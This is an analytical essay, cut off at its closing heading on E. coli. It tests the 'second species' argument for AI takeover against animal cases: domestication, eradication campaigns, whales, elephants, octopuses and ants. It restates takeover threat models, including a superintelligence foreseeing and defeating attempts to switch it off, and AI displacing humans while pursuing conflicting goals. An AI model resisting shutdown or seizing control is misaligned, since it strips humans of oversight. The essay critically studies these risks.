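# Human Dominance over Other Species as a Base Rate for AI Dominance over Humans

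## The comparison with other animals and the objection to it

According to the second species argument, artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than humans would have the kind of power over humans that humans now have over other animals, and humans would then lose control of their own future. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet people decide whether gorillas keep their forests. If people have this power because they are more intelligent, a machine more intelligent than people might gain the same power over them.

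The worry goes back at least to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, he predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) connects that prediction to the comparison with other animals. He reasons that intelligence gives humans power over other species and that humans are going to build systems with superhuman intelligence, so they face the problem of keeping power forever over entities more powerful than themselves.

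The comparison with other animals is often used as a base rate, meaning that how often an outcome occurred in similar past cases becomes the starting estimate for a new case. A critic can accept every fact about gorillas and still object that this base rate rests on one case. As far as anyone knows, only humans control the fate of other species and plan for the future of their whole species, even though other animals are clever too.

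### How its proponents put the comparison

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known version of the comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014). He attributes humans' dominant position to capabilities that the human brain has and other brains lack. The fate of gorillas, he writes, now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and the fate of humans would likewise come to depend on the actions of a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He adds that humans have an advantage because "we get to make the first move." They can try to engineer the conditions under which such a machine arises.

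A year later, in the talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom put more weight on how small the difference between humans and apes is. He compared the physicist Edward Witten with Kanzi, an ape who had mastered about 200 symbols. He said their brains are basically the same, and that only some 250,000 generations separate them from a common ancestor, which is too short a time for complicated new machinery to evolve. He concluded that relatively minor changes took our lineage from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles, and that a further change in "the substrate of thinking" could matter as much. A chimpanzee's fate depends mostly on what humans do, even though it is about twice as strong, pound for pound, as a fit man.

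Later in the same talk, he addressed the suggestion that people could simply switch off a dangerous machine. He asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had not flicked the off switch to humanity, and mimed choking to show that humans do have one. He answered that humans are "an intelligent adversary" who can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would do this much better. He concluded only that people should not be confident they have the matter under control.

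Russell named the same worry "the gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes his passage on how the ancestors of the gorilla accidentally gave rise to the human lineage about ten million years ago, and how gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Russell thinks people might solve the problem. On his account, humans lose control if they build machines that pursue fixed, badly specified objectives, so he proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want and defer to them. He has since become gloomier about the time available. In a 2026 interview that Gardels reported in *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell said that most people he talks to think machines will reach the dangerous level before anyone has solved the problem. He also said that humans might coexist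 with such systems indefinitely if designers build safety in from the beginning, which implies that he does not think the more intelligent party always takes control.

The phrase "second species" is Richard Ngo's. Ngo, an AI safety researcher, warned in 2020 that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future. His *AGI safety from first principles* expands the thought into four claims about AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the whole range of cognitive tasks that humans can:

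1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale, long-term goals.
3. By default, the goals will conflict with what people want.
4. Such AIs would then gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo is most confident of the claim about intelligence and least confident of the claim about goals. He notes that humans owe their success to a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as to intelligence, and that nobody knows whether AIs will have a similar drive. He also distinguishes how likely the argument is to be correct from how seriously people should take it. He borrows an example from Russell in which humanity receives a message from space that aliens will land within a century. Even if people doubted both the message and the aliens' hostility, they could still have good reason to prepare.

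Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote on the subject while at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is the most guarded of the four. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) calls the argument from animals "suggestive, but far from airtight". He mentions that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice, that human control over other species has limits, and that intelligence may not be the best explanation of the control humans do have. He gives more weight to the fact that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans will control many aspects of how they build AI, though he says it is a further question whether they will control enough. He still takes the comparison as a reason to be extremely careful. He bases his own estimate of the danger on six other premises, about incentives, deployment, the difficulty of alignment and so on, rather than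 on a count of species.

In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, Carlsmith (2024) reduced the argument to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary". He again denied that the logic is airtight. He called the comparison an "intuition pump", a term philosophers use for a story that prompts a judgment without proving it. He said he often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk, saying that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans.

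### The argument in premises

None of these short versions shows where the comparison needs support. A fuller one appears in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a page from a wiki that collects arguments about existential risk ("x-risk") from AI, the risk that AI destroys humanity or its future. With the wiki's steps separated out, the argument runs:

1. Humans control other species.
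2. They do so because they have greater cognitive abilities.
3. AI will exceed human cognitive abilities.
4. Therefore humans will lose control to AI.

The evidence for the first premise is that when humans and other animals want to use the same land in different ways, human wishes tend to prevail. The wiki's conclusion is stronger than line 4 because it adds that the future would lose most of its value. That addition depends on what the machines would want, so Ngo needs his claims about goals and Russell needs his account of badly specified objectives.

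"Cognitive abilities" in lines 2 and 3 is imprecise. AI Impacts points out that a calculator is better than any human at arithmetic but does not dominate anyone, so the argument must concern only some abilities. Carlsmith means a cluster that includes planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. One agent can be better than another at some of these and worse at others, but he does not think this makes comparison impossible. Houses also differ in many ways, and a mansion can still be a better place to live than a shack.

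The larger gap is between the premises and the conclusion. Lines 1 and 2 describe humans and animals, and line 3 compares AI with humans without mentioning control. Line 4 follows only with an added rule that covers both relationships. The simplest is the ranking rule, the claim that in any pair of species or agents, the more intelligent one controls the less intelligent one. A weaker rule might also be enough, but the only support in the premises for either rule is the human case.

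### Base rate, existence proof and mechanism

How much support the human case gives depends on how writers use it, and they use it in at least three ways that are easy to confuse.

One way to use the comparison is as a base rate. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) observes that the survival of tigers, gorillas and many other powerful species now depends entirely on humans. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI researcher, who said that there is "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. An appeal to a track record is an argument from frequency, in this case that the less intelligent party has usually failed to keep control, so humans should expect to fail too.

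Another writer may use the comparison only as an existence proof, since one case, however rare, is enough to show that something can happen. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a statement that humans control tigers by being smarter, so if humans stop being the smartest on the planet, "it's possible that we might also cede control". The words "possible" and "might" limit the claim to what one case can support. Russell made a similar argument against Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who had argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees either. Yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it.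 This answers Kelly, because one species with that much power over others is enough to show that dominance does not require being better at everything.

Bostrom uses the off switch to illustrate how a less capable party could lose when the more capable one foresees the attempt to stop it and prepares. This explanation can be given without mentioning animals. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks down what people say about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found six chains from four speakers on the theme that an intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable. In the study's summary of them, AI passes human level, a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent beings, and humans therefore cannot control it or bargain with it. The summary does not mention gorillas. Whether the reasoning holds depends on what AI systems can do and what people can do to stop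 them, and counting species does not help establish either.

Another objection concerns the mechanism. In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, Brock (2026) writes that the gorilla comparison gives a listener "a picture of helplessness" but does not establish which capacities would put people in that position with respect to a machine. He wants an account of what the machine could accomplish and how its accomplishments would give it power over people who may oppose it. This demand is fair, but it is separate from the objection that the base rate rests on a single case, because even an argument that met it in full could still have only one species as evidence for the base rate.

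### What a base rate is

Calculating a base rate requires a set of past cases, called a reference class. Suppose a friend opens a restaurant and wants to know how likely it is to close within three years. Over the past decade, 100 restaurants opened in her town, and 60 of them closed within three years. Those 100 restaurants are the reference class, and the base rate is 60 percent.

She could instead count only the owners who, like her, had run a restaurant before. If 20 of the 100 owners had done so, and only 6 of their restaurants closed, her base rate would be 30 percent. Both counts are accurate, and they differ only because they use different cases as the ones that resemble hers. Either way, she has to count the restaurants that stayed open as well as the ones that closed, because she can't calculate a rate from closures alone.

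The figure she chooses can serve as her prior, which is the probability she gives to closure before considering further evidence. She then moves it up or down as she learns more, for example that the rent is low and that a rival is about to open next door, and the adjusted figure is her posterior. A good prior keeps her from giving too much weight to the details of her own plan, but a poor one can mislead her until she has enough evidence to correct it.

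Now suppose that only one restaurant had ever opened in the town, and it had closed. The failure rate would be one out of one, or 100 percent, but nobody would tell the friend that she is certain to fail.

### The objection

In the objection to the second species argument, humans are like that one restaurant. Of the millions of species on Earth, only humans decide on purpose, and against resistance, whether other species survive and how they live. Humans are also the only species whose members can discuss a future for all of their kind and try to bring it about together. Whales, elephants and octopuses are intelligent too, but they do neither. If greater intelligence generally led to control, we would expect many species to control the less intelligent ones around them. Only one does, and one case cannot establish a general rule that the less capable party loses control to the more capable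 one.

Adding more animals to the list does not add independent cases, because humans are the dominant party in all of them. Whatever made humans dominant over gorillas probably also made them dominant over tigers and chimpanzees, whether that was individual intelligence, accumulated culture or something else that only humans have. We can learn from the list how far one species' power extends, but not how often greater intelligence produces such power.

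The objection counts fully against Hinton's remark about a track record, and against anyone who concludes from the gorilla comparison that the more intelligent side usually wins. It counts less against the four main proponents. Bostrom asks his audience not to be confident, Russell poses a problem, Ngo adds premises about goals, and Carlsmith concedes that the logic has holes. All four could give up the base rate and keep most of what they wrote. They would lose the comparison's implication, intended or not, that history already contains many tests of the question.

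The objection does not show that AI is safe, either. In his 2019 article Russell listed some arguments against worrying about AI that he thought hardly worth refuting. One was that machines have never killed millions of people and so, by induction, never will. He was right to dismiss it, since the lack of past cases is weak evidence about a machine that nobody has yet built. A critic who objects to generalising from one dominant species is asking for the same caution about a single case, and so has to accept that if the animal record is too thin to support a high probability that humans lose control, it can't support a low one either.

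## What it means for one species to control another's fate

The objection makes two claims about humans: only they control the fate of other species, and only they plan for the future of their whole kind. Whether the first claim is true depends on what counts as control. One species can bear on another in at least four ways, which are easy to run together:

- It affects another species when its activity changes how many of the others there are or how they live, whether or not anyone means it to.
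- It outcompetes another species when it takes food, land or other resources that both need, and the other declines.
- It manages another species when it controls the other's survival and breeding in order to get something from it.
- It decides another species' fate when it chooses, on purpose and against resistance, whether the other survives and how it lives.

The objection applies only to deciding. Resistance need not be deliberate. Rats resist by avoiding poisoned bait, and bacteria resist by evolving a defence against a drug.

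### Affecting and outcompeting

About 2.45 billion years ago, oxygen rose from a trace gas to roughly 1 percent of the atmosphere. According to *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025), the ultimate cause was cyanobacteria, microbes whose ancestors had begun making oxygen by photosynthesis long before. Severe glaciations occurred at about the same time, probably because the oxygen reacted with methane and other gases that had kept the planet warm.

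In *Dominion*, an essay on human power over nature, Desmond (2024) compares humans with cyanobacteria and writes that the oxygen these microbes released as waste caused a mass extinction. Geologists have little direct evidence of one. *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation* still considers it a reasonable inference, because oxygen damages unprotected cells and is toxic to microbes that live without it. But even if the extinction was enormous, the cyanobacteria did not control the fate of other microbes, because they could not have chosen to release less oxygen to spare them or more to finish them off.

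Humans have often affected other species in much the same way. In the nineteenth century, hunters and loggers in North America reduced the passenger pigeon from billions of birds to a handful, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914. Unlike microbes, the hunters knew they were killing birds, but they wanted meat and money and did not set out to end the species. Most of the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans on new continents and islands were probably also unintended.

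One species can also outcompete another without deciding to. Grey squirrels, which people brought to Britain from North America, have replaced red squirrels across most of England and Wales. They eat much of the same food as red squirrels and carry a virus that kills red squirrels but rarely harms grey ones. Whether red squirrels survive in an English wood therefore depends heavily on the grey squirrels there.

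### Managing

In *What is domestication?*, Purugganan (2022) defines domestication as a relationship in which one species controls another's fitness (its survival and reproduction) to gain resources or services. This definition also works for managing another species. Purugganan deliberately leaves out human intention, so the definition includes insects that farm, such as some ants. Among mammals, only humans have domesticated other animals, according to *Domestication of Other Animals*, a page from CARTA, a research centre that studies human origins.

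Early farmers probably managed other species without deciding much about their future. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) describes how rice farming attracted red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, more than 500 years before people regularly ate them. Large grains seem to have come from competition between seedlings, not from farmers selecting for yield. Charles Darwin had already written, in a passage quoted in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (2025), that people preserved the animals and plants they valued most and destroyed the others "without a thought for altering the breed". Modern breeders, by contrast, deliberately choose which traits the next generation will have.

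Under Purugganan's definition, wheat did not domesticate humans, though some popular writers have asked whether it did, since people have cleared so much of the planet to grow it. Both species may gain from the arrangement, but farmers control which wheat plants leave seed, and wheat doesn't control which farmers have children. Purugganan points out that human traits did not evolve through another species' control of human fitness.

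Lord and colleagues think that most definitions of domestication exaggerate how much control people have. Between 76 and 83 percent of dogs live outside direct human control. Free-living pigs thrive despite intensive culling and cause an estimated $800 million of damage a year in the United States alone. Lord and colleagues would instead call a population domestic if it cannot sustain itself outside a human-made environment. Kohl (2025) replies in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use* that, under this definition, bed bugs and house sparrows would be domesticated but broiler chickens would not.

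Kohl's examples show that a species can depend on humans without humans controlling it. Bed bugs need people's homes to survive, even though the people living there want to be rid of them. Taken literally, Bostrom's remark that the fate of gorillas depends on humans also describes only dependence. To show control, he would have to add that people can choose what happens to gorillas and carry out that choice. That is easy to show for gorillas but not for many other species.

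### How much of the planet humans have taken

Farmland covered 4.8 billion hectares in 2023, more than a third of all land, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025). Two thirds of it was pasture. The total has shrunk by about 2 percent since 2001 because pasture shrank more than cropland grew. Farming takes up 44 percent of land when glaciers, deserts and other barren areas are excluded, according to Our World in Data's *Half of the world’s habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024). A thousand years ago, that share was less than 4 percent.

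The figures for mammals are even more lopsided. By weight, humans make up 36 percent of all mammals, their livestock and pets 59 percent, and wild mammals on land and in the sea the remaining 5 percent, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). The wild figure is the least certain, since researchers had population counts for only about 6 percent of land mammal species and estimated the rest with a statistical model, but it stays well below 10 percent under any plausible assumptions.

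Most of this change is recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together. Wild mammals now weigh less than half that, while humans and domesticated mammals weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The total weight of marine mammals has fallen by about 70 percent, although only about 2 percent of their species have gone extinct.

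Such figures are mostly evidence that humans outcompete and manage other species, though people often cite them as proof that humans control the planet. Ranchers who cleared forest wanted pasture, and the decline of the animals that had lived there was a side effect. People manage the livestock, but the 59 percent also includes feral dogs, which nobody manages. A rise in human and cattle numbers doesn't show whether people could save or end a given species if they tried, so we have to look at cases in which they did try.

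### Deliberate eradications and rescues

Smallpox is the clearest success. In 1967 the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign in which health workers looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Rinderpest, a viral disease that killed huge numbers of cattle, was declared eradicated in 2011. Both viruses still exist in a few secure laboratories. If a virus counts as a species, few species are as completely under human control as smallpox. Governments have argued for decades about whether to destroy its last stocks, and it survives only because people have not yet chosen to do so.

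People have also decided that some species should live. By 1987 only 27 California condors remained, and biologists had caught them all for a breeding programme. There are now more than 500, many in the wild. Desmond argues that such rescues are a form of dominance too, because humans decide which animals need protection and what protection means. He's right, at least where the rescue works. But some rescues fail. Keepers have guarded the last northern white rhinos around the clock, but the last male died in 2018 and only two females remain.

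The New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals, is a harder case. From the 1950s American scientists bred the flies in enormous numbers, sterilised them with radiation and released them. A female normally mates only once, so one that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring. The United States got rid of the fly this way, and later campaigns with other governments pushed it back as far as Panama. For decades humans seemed to have decided the fly's fate and carried out that decision.

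The fly has since come back. In June 2026 it was threatening the American cattle industry for the first time in more than half a century (ABC News, *What to know about the New World screwworm fly*, 2026). Scientists from the United States, Mexico and Panama were raising sterile flies again, and by September a billion of them were in use (KSL, *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight*, 2026). But at the end of November the screwworm was still spreading across the American Southwest, and there was a shortage of sterile flies (Davies, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest*, 2026).

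The campaign had removed the screwworm from a region, but the fly survived elsewhere, so keeping it out took constant work. Smallpox requires no such work because no wild population remains. Control of a species' fate can therefore be partial and temporary, and someone who counted the screwworm as conquered in 2010 would have to revise that judgment now.

### Mainly large animals

Many species have survived much longer campaigns than the one against the screwworm. People have poisoned and trapped rats for centuries and have cleared them from a number of islands, but rats still live in almost every large city. In 1955 the WHO launched a campaign to eradicate malaria worldwide, relying heavily on the insecticide DDT. It gave up that goal in 1969, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant. Doctors began to use the antibiotic methicillin around 1960, and within about a year British researchers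 had found bacteria that could survive it.

In 1958 China launched a campaign against four pests: rats, flies, mosquitoes and sparrows. It did not rid the country of the first three, but it killed vast numbers of sparrows. Crowds banged pots to keep the birds in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. Insects that the sparrows would have eaten then damaged crops, and in 1960 the government replaced sparrows with bed bugs on the list of pests.

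Humans mainly control large animals, along with crops, livestock and a few pathogens. Large animals tend to be few, easy to find and slow to breed. A female gorilla goes about four years or more between births, whereas a rat can have several litters a year and bacteria can divide in under an hour. Species that breed fast replace their losses quickly, and individuals that survive a poison pass on whatever protected them. Most species are small, so the gorilla is not representative of the species humans live among.

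Bacteria are a counterexample to the ranking rule, on which the more intelligent party always has control. Humans are further ahead of bacteria in intelligence than they are of gorillas, yet they have much less control over bacteria. Intelligence is therefore a poor guide to who controls whom, even when humans are the more intelligent party. This offers little reassurance about AI, because humans, like gorillas, are large, easy to find and slow to breed.

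A defender of human control could reply that people have not yet used all the power they have. The Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics centre, discusses using gene drives against the screwworm. A gene drive is engineered DNA that passes to far more than the usual half of an animal's offspring, so a trait that causes sterility could spread through a population until it collapsed. In *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*, Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues (2025) consider when it would be right to end a whole species in this way. They studied the screwworm, invasive rodents and a malaria-carrying mosquito, as Texas A&M University (2025) reports, and suggest that full extinction might occasionally be acceptable.

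If gene drives work as intended, some pests survive today partly because people hesitate to use them, and humans are closer to controlling the fate of these species than past failed campaigns suggest. But nobody has yet removed a wild species with a gene drive, and a population might evolve resistance to one as it might to a poison. Until someone succeeds, it is safer to say that humans may soon control the fate of these species than that they already do.

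### Whether humans plan as a species

The objection's other claim is about species-wide planning, which involves choosing a future for the whole species and acting together to bring it about. Humans clearly do the first. People write constitutions for the world, argue about how many humans there should be and worry about the year 3000, and there is no evidence that any other animal thinks about its species as a whole. Humans have a mixed record of acting together.

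The best example is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty against the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Every member state of the United Nations has ratified it. Countries have since phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. The smallpox campaign is comparable. The Soviet Union proposed it and the United States strongly supported it, while the two countries had nuclear missiles aimed at each other.

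Humans have handled climate change less well. Governments agreed on a convention in 1992 and on the Paris Agreement in 2015, yet the world now emits over 50% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it did in 1990. Governments understood the problem and had a plan with a stated goal, but they have not carried it out. A few manufacturers made the chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol, and they were able to develop substitutes. Fossil fuels, by contrast, run most of the world economy, and each country gains from burning them while others bear much of the harm. Humans seem able to act as a species when the cost is low and few parties have to change, but find it much harder otherwise.

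AI is a test of the same ability, and so far humans have not done well on it. In March 2023 thousands of people, including Russell, signed an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months, but the laboratories did not stop. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and all three companies went on to build more capable systems. Bostrom counted it as an advantage that humans get to make the first move, but several companies and governments are each making their own moves instead of acting as a group.

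### Who does the planning

In nearly all of these cases, only part of humanity did the planning. Agriculture departments in a few countries fight the screwworm, and the WHO acts with money and permission from its member states. The Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute, asks who should take part in a decision to eradicate a species through genome modification. This is a practical question for the screwworm, which also lives in South America. A gene drive released by one government could cross borders and eradicate the species everywhere, including in countries that never agreed to it. Most people would have had no part in the decision, though some might call it humanity's choice.

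Humans also gained power over gorillas without a species-wide plan. Farmers, loggers and miners cleared forest for their own reasons, and individual governments set up the reserves where many gorillas now live. So AI systems might not need a common plan to gain power over people. The second species argument doesn't require AI systems to unite against humanity, so the critic's second claim matters less to the comparison than the first.

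Both claims of uniqueness hold in a weaker form. Humans are the only species known to decide deliberately whether some other species survive, and the only one whose members can propose a future for their whole species and sometimes bring about part of it. But humans do not control other species in general, and humanity does not usually act as a single planner. Counting states and firms separately does not add independent cases to the base rate, because their members all belong to one species and learn from one another. The American, Mexican and Panamanian campaigns against the screwworm, for instance, are not three independent cases of an intelligent species gaining control.

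## Whales, elephants, octopuses, ants and E. coli as counterexamples

Critics of the second species argument can name many species whose power does not seem to match their intelligence, including whales, elephants, octopuses, ants and the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* (E. coli).

Whales, elephants and octopuses are intelligent but control no other species, so they count against the claim that intelligence is enough by itself for control. Ants and E. coli count against a different claim, that intelligence is necessary for success, because they have little or no intelligence yet are extremely numerous and affect many other species.

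The second species argument depends only on the claim that greater intelligence is sufficient for gaining control, so its proponents can accept that some species do well by other means. But ants grow crops, tend other insects and drive rival species out of whole regions. If this amounts to controlling another species' fate, humans are not the only species that does it.

### Whales

No test measures intelligence across all species. Researchers who compare brains often count the neurons in the cerebral cortex, the outer part of a mammal's brain, because this number seems to match animals' abilities more closely than brain weight does. Human brains are not exceptionally heavy. A killer whale's weighs about 6 kilograms and a human's about 1.5.

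Two ways of counting neurons in whale brains give very different results. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) estimates that long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, which is almost twice the human number. The estimate was scaled up from counts in thin slices of ten whales' brains. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) reports only 3.2 billion neurons in a minke whale's cortex, compared with about 16 billion in a human. That figure came from breaking down half of the whale's brain, block by block, into a uniform liquid and counting cell nuclei in samples of it.

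The lower count is more credible. An earlier team estimated 12.8 billion neurons for the minke whale using tissue slices, but Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues point out that it sampled only 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. Mortensen and colleagues counted about 200 per whale. Neuron density varies severalfold across a whale's cortex, so a small sample can easily mislead. Turning the tissue into liquid removes this problem. The new figure comes from a single whale, but it is close to the number expected from the brains of related land mammals, and differences between individuals are unlikely to explain a fourfold gap.

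If the high counts were right, whales would beat humans on the measure that best tracks intelligence and still control nothing, which would be a serious problem for the view that intelligence brings control. On the low counts, whales fall between monkeys and great apes, so they are another animal less intelligent than humans. They are still far more intelligent than their prey. Pilot whales hunt squid down to about 600 metres and surely affect squid numbers, but nobody has seen whales protect a squid population or set out to destroy one.

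Whales have some of the traits that helped humans become dominant. Pilot whales live in large groups led by females. Some bottlenose dolphins in Western Australia protect their snouts with sponges while searching the seabed for fish, and calves learn this from their mothers. Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years. But whales have no hands and can't make fire under water, so they could never have cooked food or smelted metal. No one has shown that they have a language in which one whale could explain a plan to another.

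Both teams got their brains from whales that people had killed, in a hunt in the Faroe Islands and in Iceland's commercial whaling season.

### Elephants

*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that the brain of one African elephant had about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human brain. But 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the elephant needs so many there to control its trunk or to process very low-pitched calls. Its cortex weighed about twice as much as a human's but had only 5.6 billion neurons, a third of the human number and slightly fewer than a chimpanzee has.

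Elephants are a stronger counterexample than whales because they live on land and can grasp objects. They can pick up a single leaf with the trunk or break off a branch to swat flies. They can live for 60 years or more, and calves grow up in families led by older females, who know where to find water in a drought. But elephants don't have fire or, as far as anyone knows, a language like ours, and there is little sign that they improve their techniques from one generation to the next.

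Elephants change the lives of other species by pushing over trees, which can turn woodland into grassland and favour grazing animals over those that need cover. In the terms used earlier, they affect other species without deciding their fate, since they are after leaves and bark. Humans, by contrast, have argued about the fate of elephants as a species. In 1989 governments agreed to ban international trade in ivory because hunters were killing so many elephants.

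### Octopuses

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly as many as a dog. But according to *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, three fifths are in the arms, while the central brain has only 45 to 50 million. Just about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, the arms and the large lobes behind the eyes. The brain chooses and starts an action, and the arms work out much of the detail themselves.

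Octopuses are good at solving problems on their own. They can learn to get through a maze or unscrew a jar lid, and captive ones recognise their keepers and try to escape from their tanks, according to *On the importance of integrating comparative anatomy and One Health perspectives*. One species carries coconut shells around and hides under them.

Octopuses are "big-brained but short-lived", according to a Conversation article on whether they could one day rule the world. Most species live only a year or two. A female usually stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies around the time they hatch, so her young never meet her. An octopus that discovers a better way to open a clam doesn't pass the method on, and even a much cleverer octopus would have to start from nothing.

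| | Can grasp objects | Long life | Young learn from elders | Language | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elephants | With the trunk | Yes | Yes | None known | No |
| Whales | Only with the mouth | Yes, in many species | Yes | None known | No |
| Octopuses | With eight arms | No | No | None known | No |

A defender of the second species argument can use these differences to explain why each animal failed to gain control. The explanations are plausible, but they imply that intelligence is not enough. Gaining control also requires a suitable body and surroundings, and some way to pass on what individuals learn. The defender has to show that an AI system would have whatever else is needed, or could get it.

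The three animals also differ from humans in intelligence, so they can't show what would happen to a species that had human intelligence but lacked, say, hands, and no such species exists. They are good evidence that fairly intelligent species often don't gain control, but it is hard to tell from them which missing trait explains this.

### Ants

Ants are the strongest counterexample to the claim that humans are unique. There are about 20 quadrillion of them, or 2.5 million for every person, according to an estimate that Fayle and Klimes (2022) discuss in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*. Together they weigh about a fifth as much as humanity. Fayle and Klimes think the estimate is probably too low, because researchers have sampled few ants in soil and treetops. Each ant has a tiny brain; a desert harvester ant has about 90,000 brain cells, as Stolte (2021) reports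 in *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains*.

About 250 species of ant in the Americas grow fungus for food. Leafcutter ants, the best known, carry pieces of fresh leaf into the nest and grow the fungus on them. The fungus produces nutritious swellings that workers feed to the larvae, according to *The fungus Escovopsis*. The ants also use bacteria to protect the crop from disease. The entomologist Ted Schultz told Golembiewski (2024) that when a young queen leaves to found a colony, she carries some of her mother's fungus in her mouth. Schultz noted that humans have farmed for only 12,000 years.

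Ants have farmed fungi for about 66 million years, according to Schultz, Sosa-Calvo and colleagues, in *The coevolution of fungus-ant agriculture*. They date its start to the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs, which cut off sunlight and left fungi plenty of dead matter to grow on. For more than half of that time, the ants grew fungi that could also live in the wild, as many ant species still do. About 27 million years ago, as parts of South America became drier, one fungus population was probably cut off from its wild relatives in the wet forests, and its descendants can live only with ants. Branstetter, Ješovnik and colleagues (2017), in *Dry habitats were crucibles of domestication in the evolution of agriculture*, had reached a similar conclusion from the ants' family tree.

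Other ants keep insects such as aphids, which suck sap from plants and excrete a sugary liquid called honeydew that the ants drink. In return, the ants drive off ladybirds and other predators. Some American ants store the eggs of the corn root aphid in their nests over the winter and carry the young to the roots of plants in spring. Ants sometimes eat the aphids too, much as dairy farmers slaughter some of their cows.

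Ants can also push out native species. Argentine ants from different nests often treat one another as nestmates, so they fight other ants instead of each other and can form enormous groups called supercolonies. One stretches about 6,000 kilometres along the coast of southern Europe. People carried Argentine ants out of South America in cargo, and the ants have since displaced native ants in much of California and around the Mediterranean. *Competitive assembly of South Pacific invasive ant communities* reports that another invader, the yellow crazy ant, made up about half of all the ants researchers caught on some South Pacific islands. This figure doesn't show how many native ants lived there before the invader came.

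### Whether ants control another species' fate

By the earlier definitions, Argentine ants outcompete native ants, and leafcutter ants manage their fungus. Ants that store aphid eggs arguably manage the aphids.

The ants depend on the fungus as well. Farming probably became irreversible when their ancestors lost the ability to make arginine, a protein building block that they now get from the fungus, according to *Reciprocal genomic evolution in the ant–fungus agricultural symbiosis*. Leafcutters therefore can't give up farming, whereas a human farmer can switch from wheat to another crop. This dependence doesn't mean that the fungus manages the ants, any more than wheat manages farmers.

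None of this amounts to deciding another species' fate, which would require ants to have some idea of what will happen to the other species and the ability to choose a different outcome. There is no evidence that they have either. Argentine ants attack the rivals they meet, and millions of these fights eliminate the native species. A colony could not agree to spare some native ants so that the species survives.

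Yellow crazy ants have killed millions of red crabs on Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean, without planning to. Humans did plan how to control the ants. The ants live partly on honeydew from an insect that feeds on the island's trees, so in 2016 Australian scientists began releasing a tiny wasp that kills this insect, aiming to reduce the number of ants and help the crabs recover.

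The critic's claim therefore holds, but partly because of how it is worded. If control has to be on purpose, a species that can't form purposes is ruled out, however much power it has. Ants therefore can't show that control is possible without intelligence, and we learn little about nature from their lack of control. If control didn't have to be on purpose, humans would not be the only species to have it, since some termites and beetles also farm fungus.

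The wording matters because people who worry about AI mostly care about the outcome. The ants did not mean to harm the red crabs, but the crabs were no better off for that. If AI systems displaced humans as a side effect of pursuing other goals, humans would have lost control of their future even if no AI system had intended it. A proponent might therefore count ants as a second case of dominance, but ants would support the argument poorly. Their success owes little to individual intelligence, and they dominate some animals with much larger brains, including crabs.

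### E. coli

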